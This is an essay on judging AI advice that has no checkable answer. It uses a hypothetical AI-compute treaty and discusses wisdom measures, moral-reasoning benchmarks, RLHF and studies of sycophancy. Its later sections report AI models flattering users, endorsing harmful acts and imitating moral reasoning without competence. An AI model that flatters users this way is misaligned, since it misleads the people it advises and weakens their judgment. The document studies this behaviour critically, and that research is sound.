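# Judging the quality of AI advice on questions without ground truth

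## Which requests for advice have no answer to check against

People can often check whether an AI system's advice was good, for example by running the code it wrote or comparing its tax calculation with the tax office's. Advice on strategy, moral questions and the distant future is harder to judge because there is no known answer to check it against at the time of asking, and for some questions there may never be one. Anyone who has employed a consultant or a general has faced this problem. It is now a technical problem too, because developers train AI systems on judgments of the systems' answers, so they need some way to judge answers they can't check.

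Suppose a government must decide whether to join a two-year international limit on training the most capable AI systems. The agreement caps the computing power that anyone in a member state may use to train a single system, and members vote at the end on whether to extend it. Officials ask an AI adviser, which writes a ten-page memo recommending that the country join. Its main reasons are that most other states will keep to the cap, that the country will do better inside the agreement than outside it, and that the added safety outweighs any complaint from the people who lose by the delay. The minister wants to know whether to believe the memo.

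The treaty is invented, but others have worked out similar terms in some detail. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute and, as one way to end it, a fixed term that concludes with a conference and a vote. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the full text of an agreement for a much longer halt, which would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. Governments have so far asked for less. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification but proposes no limit on training. Goldhaber,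 in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines every government in the world consulting AI systems about agreements of this kind, and concedes that validating their recommendations might be too hard.

The matter is pressing because so many people use AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much AI systems should decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, while Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI defended human control. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Anthropic's chief executive,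 Dario Amodei, denied that he favours surrendering free will and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task. Advice fits neither description well, because a minister who signs whatever an adviser recommends still holds office but no longer makes the decisions.

### Taking the request apart

Ground truth is an answer that is fixed independently of the judges and that they can use to mark advice right or wrong. It can be missing because the answer comes late, because it depends on what would have happened under a different choice, or because people dispute whether there is an answer at all. The government's request has all three problems.

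Whether other states will comply calls for a forecast, which events can settle if the question is made more precise: will any member train a system above the cap before the two years are out? The answer won't be available until the end of 2028, but the officials need it now. In the scenario that Finke assumes, no state can shut down another's AI development, so the main reason to comply is the damage to a state's reputation if it cheats, and nobody knows whether that would be enough for two years. The truth may also never come out. Scher and colleagues expect each party to want assurance that the others run no secret projects, so their draft relies on chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers. If all of these miss a violation, the judges would wrongly score the forecast against an official record of perfect compliance.

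Suppose the government follows advice to join the agreement, and two years later the economy has grown by 1.5 per cent a year and no AI system has caused a disaster. We still can't tell whether the advice was sound. If the country would have grown by 2.5 per cent a year outside the agreement, also without a disaster, then it gave up a percentage point of growth a year for nothing. If its refusal would have wrecked the agreement and a disaster would have followed, joining was well worth it. Let V(join) and V(out) be how well things go on each path. The advice is right when V(join) − V(out) is greater than zero, but we can only ever observe one of the two terms, however long we wait.

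The missing term is also hard to estimate. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think an American–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would hold until the next-closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They weigh these delays against the loss of useful AI capabilities, the risk that verification leaks sensitive information, and costs to industry and financial markets. Finke points out that a cap on compute would not stop progress, because training data and algorithms would keep improving, and that developers who expect the cap to lapse could use the time to prepare for a burst of training afterwards. These are all claims about the difference an agreement makes, and checking them would require observing the same years both with and without the agreement.

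Officials might ask what the government owes to people who would gain from faster progress. Even if they had every fact they wanted, including that a limit on progress would delay a cancer drug by two years, that 4,000 citizens would die waiting for it, and that the limit would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, they would still have to decide whether that trade is fair. It is hard to see what further fact would settle the question. Moral realists hold that it has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, which subjectivists and other anti-realists deny.

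Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, leaves that dispute open. A philosopher who works at Anthropic, he names ethics as the clearest case where there may be no objectively right way to reason, and gives the example of medical experiments on pigs: it is not obvious that our existing moral practices extend to the case in a single correct way. People can nevertheless care a great deal about how an AI system extends them, because they want it done in the way they would endorse on reflection. So anti-realism does not let the adviser off. A memo that waves away the 4,000 patients might still be a bad memo by the government's own lights, even if no other standard exists. (Whether "wise" is the word for a memo that does better is a further matter.)

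Few requests separate these parts, and the memo combines them in the single word "join". A crude model shows how. Let p be the chance that the other members comply, B the benefit of the limit if they do (with no benefit if they don't), and C the harm from joining, which here comes only from delayed goods such as late medicines. Joining is better when pB > C. With p at 0.6, B at 10 and C at 4, the expected benefit is 6 and the advice is to join. An adviser that has the same facts but gives three times as much weight to the harm to people who wait would set C at 12 and advise staying out.

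Suppose everybody then complies. The officials can now check the forecast, but the full benefit of 10 is still more than 4 and less than 12, so the disagreement about joining remains. B is also still an estimate, because it compares the world under the limit with a world without it, which nobody observed. The forecast has a little of this problem too, because if the country stays out, nobody learns whether others would have complied had it joined.

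Personal requests mix the same kinds of questions. A woman who asks whether to give up a job abroad to look after her sick father is asking how long his illness will last, whether she would be better off staying where she is, and what a daughter owes him.

Some of the memo's claims can be checked today. If it describes four months as rather short notice for leaving a treaty, an official can check that against Finke, who places four months at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. An official who finds the legal details correct learns something about how careful the adviser is, but little about whether to join.

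### Delayed feedback and no feedback

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on using AI systems to help make AI systems safe, Carlsmith groups philosophy, futurism and some political debate as "conceptual research". He defines this as work that people evaluate by thinking and arguing about it, with no experiment or formal proof to correct them before they have to act. A forecast about 2028 counts as conceptual research in 2026 because nobody can check it yet, although judges are in a better position than they would be if the answer never came. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test its predictions.

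Within this group, Carlsmith distinguishes ethics from the rest, a distinction he introduces tentatively and then broadly accepts. Futurism and safety cases (structured arguments that an AI system will not cause serious harm) are hard to evaluate because the data arrive too late, but people can check similar claims elsewhere. They can grade forecasts over shorter periods, or old forecasts whose dates have passed, and they can see how safety cases held up where less was at stake. In ethics, nobody ever gets feedback of this kind. People can record how moral opinion changed and where it settled, but that record doesn't show whether it settled in the right place.

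For the government, the compliance forecast is therefore the most testable part of the memo. Finke surveys arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and officials could ask the adviser to predict how states behaved under treaties like these, provided it had not already read how they turned out. How far success there would carry over to a treaty on AI is a separate, hard question. There is no such test for the duty to the patients, because earlier arguments about who should wait for scarce medicines produced many opinions but no correct answers to score the adviser against.

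The strategic choice fits the contrast less well. When thousands of people face similar decisions, as in medicine, researchers can compare those who took the advice with those who did not, ideally after assigning them at random, and so estimate on average what would have happened otherwise. With only one AI treaty and two leading AI powers, no such comparison is possible. The minister therefore has nearly as little chance of learning the answer about strategy as the answer about morality, although far fewer people doubt that the strategic question has an answer.

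The contrast seems right about answers, but moral advice can still be evaluated in other ways. Carlsmith himself observes that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work or a forceful objection, even while they disagree on the big questions. Competent readers would notice if the memo's moral paragraph contradicted itself, relied on a false figure, or left out the patients entirely.

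### The memo and the system that wrote it

When nobody can check whether advice is correct, a judge can still evaluate the advice itself (output evaluation) or the system or reasoning that produced it (process evaluation). Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a textbook on string theory. A physicist can read the book and work through its claims, while someone who knows no physics can ask about the authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it.

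Most real judging mixes the two, as in Carlsmith's example of a murder suspect called Bob, who gives the police a detailed and consistent account of his evening. The investigator believes him partly because of the detail, and partly because Bob does not seem able to invent so much of it without a slip. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it easily, and the same account would prove much less. The memo has this weakness because an AI system can produce ten orderly pages for either conclusion, with the main objections answered, in minutes. The same pages from a civil servant would be evidence of several days' thought.

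Officials can examine the process that produced the advice. The adviser comes from a company, and the limit would restrict what that company may train. Goldhaber warns that developers have a strong incentive to push subtly against concerns about catastrophic risk. A recommendation to join goes against that incentive and perhaps deserves slightly more trust, though a company ahead of its rivals might welcome a limit that would preserve its lead. The officials could ask how the company trained the system, and repeat the request with the company's name in it to see whether the advice changes.

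### What grades can and cannot establish

Grades of advice can be reliable without being valid, whoever gives them. Reliability is the degree to which judges, or repeated judgments, agree with one another. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it should, which here is the soundness of the advice. Suppose five officials grade two rival memos out of ten. The memo for joining gets 8, 8, 9, 8 and 8, and the memo for staying out gets 4, 5, 4, 4 and 5. These grades are highly reliable, but they may reflect only a house style that all five officials learned in the same ministry.

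Reliability limits how valid grades can be. Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of exam scores, treats each score as a "true score" plus random error, and defines reliability, ρ, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores. The scores therefore cannot correlate with anything else, including soundness, at more than √ρ. Grades with a reliability of 0.49, for example, can correlate with soundness at 0.7 at most. High reliability does not guarantee validity, and even grades with a reliability of 0.95 can have zero correlation with soundness. The term "true score" is misleading, because it means only the average grade a memo would get over endless repeated gradings, including any bias that all the judges share. Anyone can estimate reliability from the grades alone, but measuring validity directly also requires the right answers, which nobody has in these cases.

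Grades also shape the adviser because, as Carlsmith notes, developers can train directly on them. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, typically so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, raters should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the adviser towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Raters can check a sum or a date before they choose. With the treaty, they choose between two memos in 2026 but don't learn about compliance until 2028, so the training rewards whatever looks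 sound to them in 2026. This allows sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to affirm the user's view or conduct more than its merits warrant.

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a person. It receives the request, one or more answers and instructions, such as to score each memo from 1 to 10 for soundness, and it returns a score or a choice, often with reasons. Developers like AI judges because they are fast and cheap, and because their grades can replace human grades in training. Some judges follow written principles and others learn to imitate human grades. Carlsmith counts both approaches as scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. A natural way to test an AI judge is to compare its choices with people's. If it picks the same memo as the officials in 90 pairs out of 100, it is a good substitute for the officials,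 but this agreement rate doesn't measure how often the officials picked the sounder memo.

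## What it means for advice to be wise

People who call advice wise may mean that it turned out well, that it was well reasoned given what anyone knew at the time, that the person who took it would endorse it after reflection, or that it matches a moral truth. Advice that meets one of these standards usually meets the others, so people seldom say which they mean. But some advice meets only some of them, so anyone who grades an AI adviser has to choose which standard to use.

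Suppose a man of sixty with £100,000 in savings asks an adviser how to pay for his retirement, and the adviser tells him to put everything into a mining company that has not yet found ore. Nineteen in twenty such companies fail and leave their shares worthless, while shares in the twentieth rise tenfold. On average, the plan would leave him with £50,000, half of what he has now. He follows the advice, the company finds copper, and he retires with £1 million.

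The advice was badly reasoned but turned out very well. Whether he would endorse it after reflection depends on him. Most people would probably admit that they had been lucky, but a man who saw no point in a modest pension might say he had always wanted a one-in-twenty chance of a million. If £30,000 of the money was his daughter's, it may have been wrong to advise him to gamble it, regardless of the gain from the copper.

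Suppose a couple ask whether to open a steak restaurant. The adviser compares rents, counts the passing trade, finds a lease that they can leave after a year and tells them to keep six months' costs in the bank. Eight months after they open, a sinkhole that no survey could have predicted destroys the street, and they lose everything. The reasoning was good, although the result was terrible, and after thinking it over the couple say that they would follow the same advice again. But if it is a moral truth that killing cattle for food is wrong, the advice was wrong when the adviser gave it, even though it was careful and the couple still stand by it.

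### Judging a decision by its result

People confuse good results with good reasoning even when they know better. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles for money. In one case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

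By a rough calculation, the operation gives him 13.8 more years on average (92 per cent of 15), compared with 10 without it. These figures are the same in both versions, but the students rated the decision as better when the patient survived. They also thought the decision-maker more competent, and were more willing to let that person decide for them, when the outcome was good. With the gambles, they rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. Students whom the experimenters asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes still did.

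Baron and Hershey made sure the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Otherwise, the students might have been right to consider the outcome. If a doctor may have noticed something in a scan that her judge never saw, a good result makes it somewhat more likely that she did. An AI adviser that has read far more than its judge is often in the doctor's position, so judges can't ignore its results altogether. But luck makes any single result weak evidence, and judges still shouldn't mark down the restaurant advice because of the sinkhole.

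In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) proposes a test for AI advisers in which raters judge each recommendation by the information the system had at that stage. Hidden facts and later events cannot make a justified decision inadequate. But if the scenario requires the system to ask a question before making a serious recommendation and it doesn't, it fails that stage, even if the missing fact emerges later.

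### How psychologists score wisdom

Psychologists have tried to measure wisdom in people since the 1980s, when Paul Baltes and colleagues began the first research programme on it at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. As *Looking Beyond Linear* recounts, they defined wisdom as expert knowledge about the "fundamental pragmatics of life". In their test, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, a person hears a short description of a difficult problem and thinks aloud about it. Raters then score a transcript on five criteria:

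- factual knowledge about the matter, for example that old and young people look back on their lives for different reasons;
- procedural knowledge, or how to deal with the matter;
- lifespan contextualism, which means taking account of a person's age, history and culture;
- value relativism, which means accepting that people have different values and goals;
- recognition and management of uncertainty.

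Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, asked people in Austria what someone might consider and do on realising that they had not achieved what they once wanted. Ten trained students, two for each criterion, rated the answers from 1 to 7 by how closely they matched an ideal response. *Wisdom and value orientations*, which used the same problem, took the mean of the ten ratings as the total score. If a person's pairs of ratings are 5 and 6, 5 and 5, 3 and 4, 6 and 5, and, for uncertainty, 2 and 3, the total score is 4.4. The average doesn't show that this person hardly ever admits to doubt, which could be the most important fault in an adviser. Piran therefore reports nine components separately and uses the weakest, not the average, as a secondary summary.

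The Berlin test was not designed to grade advice. According to *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, the test's problems are deliberately vague so that people will reflect on them in general terms, and critics have objected that it fails to draw out concrete advice. The test also rewards value relativism, which is odd if there are moral truths. One of Glück and colleagues' model answers for this criterion says that in conflicts over values nobody is ever simply right. That may be true when a couple disagree about work and family. But a respondent who said it about a husband who beats his wife would deserve a low mark, and a rater relying only on the criterion might give a high one.

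Robson's *Dear AI* describes how the psychologist Igor Grossmann scores what he calls wise reasoning. Participants think aloud about letters to an advice column or reports of international disputes, and raters look for recognition of the limits of one's knowledge, awareness that things may change, attention to several perspectives, a search for compromise and an attempt to resolve the conflict. People with higher scores reported happier relationships and more satisfaction with life, and the scores predicted wellbeing better than IQ alone did. This is some evidence that the scores measure something useful, though a person who reasons well about disputes may still give poor advice about a pension.

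People who do well on one of these tests don't necessarily do well on the others, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same thing. Glück and colleagues gave four established measures to 47 people whom others had nominated as wise and to 123 controls, though they scored the Berlin test for only 47 of the controls. They describe the correlations between wisdom measures, in their own work and other people's, as surprisingly low, and warn that the choice of measure can strongly affect a study's results.

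A high score would not show whether the government should join the treaty. A memo for joining and a memo for staying out could both show knowledge of past agreements, allow for different values and state that nobody knows how other states will behave. Each memo might earn 6 out of 7 on every Berlin criterion.

### Perspectival metacognition

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues look for what the rival accounts have in common. They think people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, for instance because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is unlike anything in past experience. People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how events will unfold, and formal procedures. These strategies often conflict ("look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost"), so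 a wise person also needs ways to gather the right information, choose between them, and notice when one is producing nonsense.

Johnson and colleagues call the skills involved "perspectival metacognition", where metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. The main ones are sensitivity to context, intellectual humility, balancing people's interests and integrating different perspectives. In their example, a leading cardiologist called Daphne realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms, asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers how far his knowledge applies to this unusual case, and adopts his view. An AI adviser might use the same skills by asking for a missing document or by telling the user to trust a local lawyer over it.

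On this account, the goal of such reasoning is to see the situation as clearly as possible, while the goal of other kinds of reasoning is to find a single correct answer. That seems right for a family quarrel over an inheritance. It fits the mining shares case less well, because the adviser there needed to multiply and believe the result.

Existing tests of metacognition in AI systems mostly check calibration: whether a system that says it is 80 per cent sure is right 80 per cent of the time. Calibration is well understood, but testers need the right answers to measure it. Johnson and colleagues suggest starting instead from the dilemmas that psychologists use to score wise reasoning in people. Testers would write new, detailed versions, since AI systems have probably read the published ones. Experts would then score the reasoning as well as the recommendation, and AI judges could replace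 them if the two sets of scores came to agree. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) had already compared GPT-4 with expert coders at finding humility and perspective-taking in 347 adults' accounts of conflicts at work.

Johnson and colleagues would also include dilemmas that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. They think no such benchmark can replace watching how systems deal with the real world, which is a reason to introduce them slowly.

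### Scores of current systems

In an early, informal test for Robson's 2024 article, Grossmann's team gave GPT-4 and Claude Opus prompts based on the advice-column letters, including one from a newly married woman whose husband insists that they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4 recommended an honest talk, a compromise and perhaps counselling. It scored 2 out of 3 for recognising possible change, for seeking compromise and for predicting how the conflict might be resolved, and 0 for both humility and attention to other perspectives. Grossmann called the analysis "quick and dirty", and both models are long out of date.

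On the short questionnaire in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), nine families of newer models averaged 90.4 out of 100 for practical wisdom, higher than for truthfulness, justice, courage or temperance. GPT scored 92.3, Gemini 90.6 and Claude 89.3. Because the scores are all so close to the maximum, they hardly distinguish a wise adviser from a merely sensible one.

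MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) is a harder benchmark. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of a large set of moral dilemmas, such as whether the answer identifies a particular person's interests. An AI judge decides whether a system's answer meets each criterion. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) suspected that this format understates what the systems know, since nobody puts every relevant consideration into a single answer. They asked the systems to write their own criteria for the same dilemmas, then measured how much of the philosophers' lists these covered.

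| System | Score for its own analysis | Share of the philosophers' criteria in its list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

The philosophers' lists had faults too. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of them broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting them raised the systems' scores by 18.4 points on average. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the systems are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested.

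The bottom row of the table is a reason for caution about part of that conclusion. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote a more complete list than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its analysis was far worse. Either knowledge of the relevant considerations is now very common among AI systems, or the AI judge too readily decides that two criteria make the same point. In both cases, the list is weak evidence of whether a system can weigh the considerations and reach a sensible recommendation, which is what someone asking for advice needs. Zhu and Lazar treat listing considerations and weighing them as separate tasks.

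### Three standards for moral advice

If there are moral facts, good moral advice matches them, and an ideal test would compare the adviser's verdicts with a list of correct ones, but nobody has such a list. Testers can instead use cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as torturing a child for fun. An adviser that got these wrong would be a bad one on any theory, but getting them right proves much less, because the adviser may only be predicting what people say. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, including the belief that multiplication always makes a number larger. Likewise, a system that perfectly predicted the moral opinions of slave owners would have approved of slavery.

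The second standard is what people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith calls philosophy that meets this standard "human-like philosophy". He usually pictures reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium. A person tests a general principle against particular cases and, where the principle clashes with an intuition, revises one or the other until they fit together as well as possible. For example, someone who believes the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure might consider a surgeon who kills a healthy visitor to save five patients with the visitor's organs. They must then give up the principle, amend it, or accept the killing.

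As a rough test of this standard, evaluators could give users the adviser's recommendation, the relevant facts and the strongest objections, leave them a week to think, and count how many still endorse the recommendation. They would need to be careful about who guides the thinking. Carlsmith describes a highly capable AI system that can predict when a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how the system phrases it. If the adviser guides the users' thinking, it may be mostly responsible for their approval.

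Even without any such influence, people may reach different answers after reflection. Suppose 100 citizens consider whether hospitals may use pigs in medical experiments, and after a week of honest thought 55 say yes and 45 say no. An adviser that said yes was right by the standards of 55 people. Carlsmith accepts that this can happen and compares the question of whose philosophy an AI system should follow to that of whose goals it should serve. Answering either question requires naming a person or a group.

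That reply works well enough for the couple with the restaurant, since the money is theirs and their reflection is the obvious one to consult. It works badly when advice affects people who would disagree with the person asking. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay argued that, since people disagree so much, much of human philosophy must be mistaken, and that AI developers seem to face a choice between imposing one tradition on everybody and reproducing the whole range, errors included. Peter Singer objected to reflective equilibrium in 1974 on the grounds that if a moral theory is valid because it fits considered judgments, its validity will vary with whose judgments they are. The standard can still be useful, but a score based on it can't be interpreted unless the tester specifies whose reflection it refers to.

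The third standard is sound procedure alone. On this view, good advice gets the facts right, considers everyone affected, weighs the considerations openly and reaches a recommendation that follows from them. The standard's great practical advantage is that people can grade advice by it now, which is roughly what MoReBench does.

Procedure is less neutral than it looks, however, because somebody has to decide which considerations are relevant. A philosopher who includes the pigs' suffering in the criteria will mark down an answer that omits it, but another philosopher may never think to include it. When reasonable assumptions lead to different verdicts, Piran's solution is to write a separate set of criteria for each assumption and report a score for each set. An adviser might then score well on the criteria of people who give animals' interests great weight and badly on everyone else's. Reporting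 separate scores is honest, but a minister deciding whether to approve the experiments will still have to choose between them.

### Marks of wisdom without competence

A system might show every sign raters look for without having the abilities those signs usually indicate in people. Grossmann told Robson that showing something that resembles wise reasoning is very different from using it. Johnson and colleagues warn that training a system on its outputs alone could produce one that often makes the decisions a wise person would without being wise itself.

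*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a *Nature* paper by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations. A system that imitates moral reasoning without understanding it poses what they call the "facsimile problem".

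Someone with a single question may not care how a system arrived at good advice, but it matters when people rely on the system in cases that nobody has tested. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives the example of a system that decides how to allocate organ transplants. If the system gave the right answers in a hundred test cases because it had learned which phrases go with which verdicts, it might fail when a patient's situation was new. The authors argue that proof of competence is probably the best evidence that a system will perform reliably at scale.

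There is some evidence that models imitate moral reasoning. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 language models and classified more than 600 answers using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The answers fell overwhelmingly into the highest, "post-conventional" level, which few adults reach. It seems more likely that the models learned to give such answers from writing about Kohlberg in their training data than that they are more mature than most adults. Zhu and Lazar cite stronger evidence from Shaw and colleagues, who found that emotional details with no moral relevance shifted models' judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

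A system can also have an ability and not use it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested whether four recent models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, would avoid inferring too much about cause and effect from a statistical relationship. In an academic setting, they were suitably cautious in 91.7 to 100 per cent of answers. When a request for practical advice involved the same relationship, the figure fell to between 6.7 and 18.3 per cent. The caution returned when the experimenters prompted the models to correct their first answers, so the models evidently had the ability. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that advanced systems will become capable of human-like philosophy more or less by default, and that getting them to do it is the harder task. The results also mean that a system's caution in an academic test is poor evidence that it will be cautious when giving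 practical advice.

Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests to find out whether a system's advice responds to the right things. Suppose a hospital asks whether it may release patient data to researchers, and the adviser says no because the data would identify people. The advice should stay the same if the researchers just ask again more insistently, but the advice should change if an audit shows that the hospital has since removed every identifying detail. An adviser that always says no would pass the first test and fail the second, and one that gives in to any pressure would do the reverse.

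Piran's framework scores both, and gives no credit for sticking to an answer that was inadequate to begin with. Cautious wording and lists of affected parties earn credit only if they affect the decision. Suppose the scenario calls for the adviser to say what should reopen the question. An adviser that approves the release and says that any new sign of identifiable data should reopen it gets 4 out of 4 for its handling of evidence. An adviser that approves the release without this condition gets 3.

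So far this is a design supported by some simulations and a small study of an earlier scoring scheme. Piran leaves open whether the scores would predict good decisions better than ordinary capability tests. Once developers train systems on such scenarios, a system could learn when testers expect it to change its mind, much as it could learn to sound humble.

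## Why people rate agreeable advice highly

The cheapest way to grade advice is to ask the people who received it to rate it. A company that runs a chatbot can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer and collect grades without paying judges. The adviser's approval score is then the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-up, or the average rating if users rate on a scale. But a man who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother can only grade how the answer reads.

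Suppose this man asks two advisers about the quarrel. One says he overreacted and gives reasons he would rate 7 out of 10 if the quarrel were somebody else's. The other says he was right, but gives weaker reasons that he would rate 6. If he adds a bonus, b, of 2 points to any answer that agrees with him, he rates the worse advice 8 and the better advice 7. His ratings put the better advice first only if b is less than 1. Researchers can't observe b directly, but they can vary how much a chatbot agrees with people and measure how the ratings change.

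### How often AI systems take the user's side

The best-known measurements come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight systems, on three sets of prompts. The first set contained 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. An AI judge recorded whether each response endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

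On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the figures for the three sets are 48, 51 and 47, which average 48.7. On the open-ended requests, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time and the models about 87 per cent. The Decoder reports that individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate on these requests. The models also sided with 51 per cent of the Reddit posters, none of whom the forum had supported, and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts.

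These rates leave out every response that gave no explicit verdict. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 responses to open-ended requests counted. A model that discussed both sides without giving a verdict in two answers out of three, and approved in most of the rest, would still score very high. Reddit users are also an unusual group to use as a baseline, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results with paid online workers.

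Companies have since replaced most of these models, but the newer ones still tend to side with the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Each message described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

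### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things. The table shows how the ratings of people who got the agreeing reply differed from those of people who got the critical one.

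| Rating (1 to 7) | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement.

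Participants rated the agreeing replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the source more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. Many called the agreeing models "objective", "fair" or "honest". People often go to a chatbot for objectivity. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) describes a user who valued answers "based on analysis and data, not human emotions". In one of the experiments, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser more objective, so a high rating for objectivity may be a sign that the sycophancy influenced the rater.

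The experiments compare agreement with disapproval and have no group that received neither. Suppose people who talk to nobody rate themselves at 4 for being in the right. A one-point gap would appear if an agreeing chatbot raised that rating to 5 and a critical one left it at 4, but also if the agreeing chatbot left it at 4 and the critical one lowered it to 3. Sycophancy would have distorted people's judgment only in the first case. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval.

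*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* paper, did include a neutral chatbot. It presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This suggests that some of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the critical replies. It doesn't settle the matter, because people can think they are in the right without blaming the other person.

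Ibrahim and colleagues also offer the clearest evidence of what people like about agreement. They had 391 people discuss a personal problem with either the agreeing or the neutral chatbot. People rated the agreeing one higher for emotional support and for making them feel good about themselves, but ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. In another experiment, 500 people talked to unlabelled agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the agreeing one, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

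Feeling understood is a benefit, and a lonely person may reasonably want it more than advice. But a single thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user got good advice or just felt understood. In a three-week study by the same team, participants in the sycophantic group also found their conversations more helpful and felt more inclined to act on the advice than those in the neutral group. Asking users to rate helpfulness separately therefore might not remove b, because the pleasant feeling could affect that rating too.

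### An experiment in which sycophantic advice drew people together

If agreement entrenches people, two users with opposite inclinations should end up further apart after each consults a sycophantic adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions that social scientists often study, most of them for real money. In one, participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. In others, they estimated a tax bill, divided savings between a bank account and a fund, or said how far they supported a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

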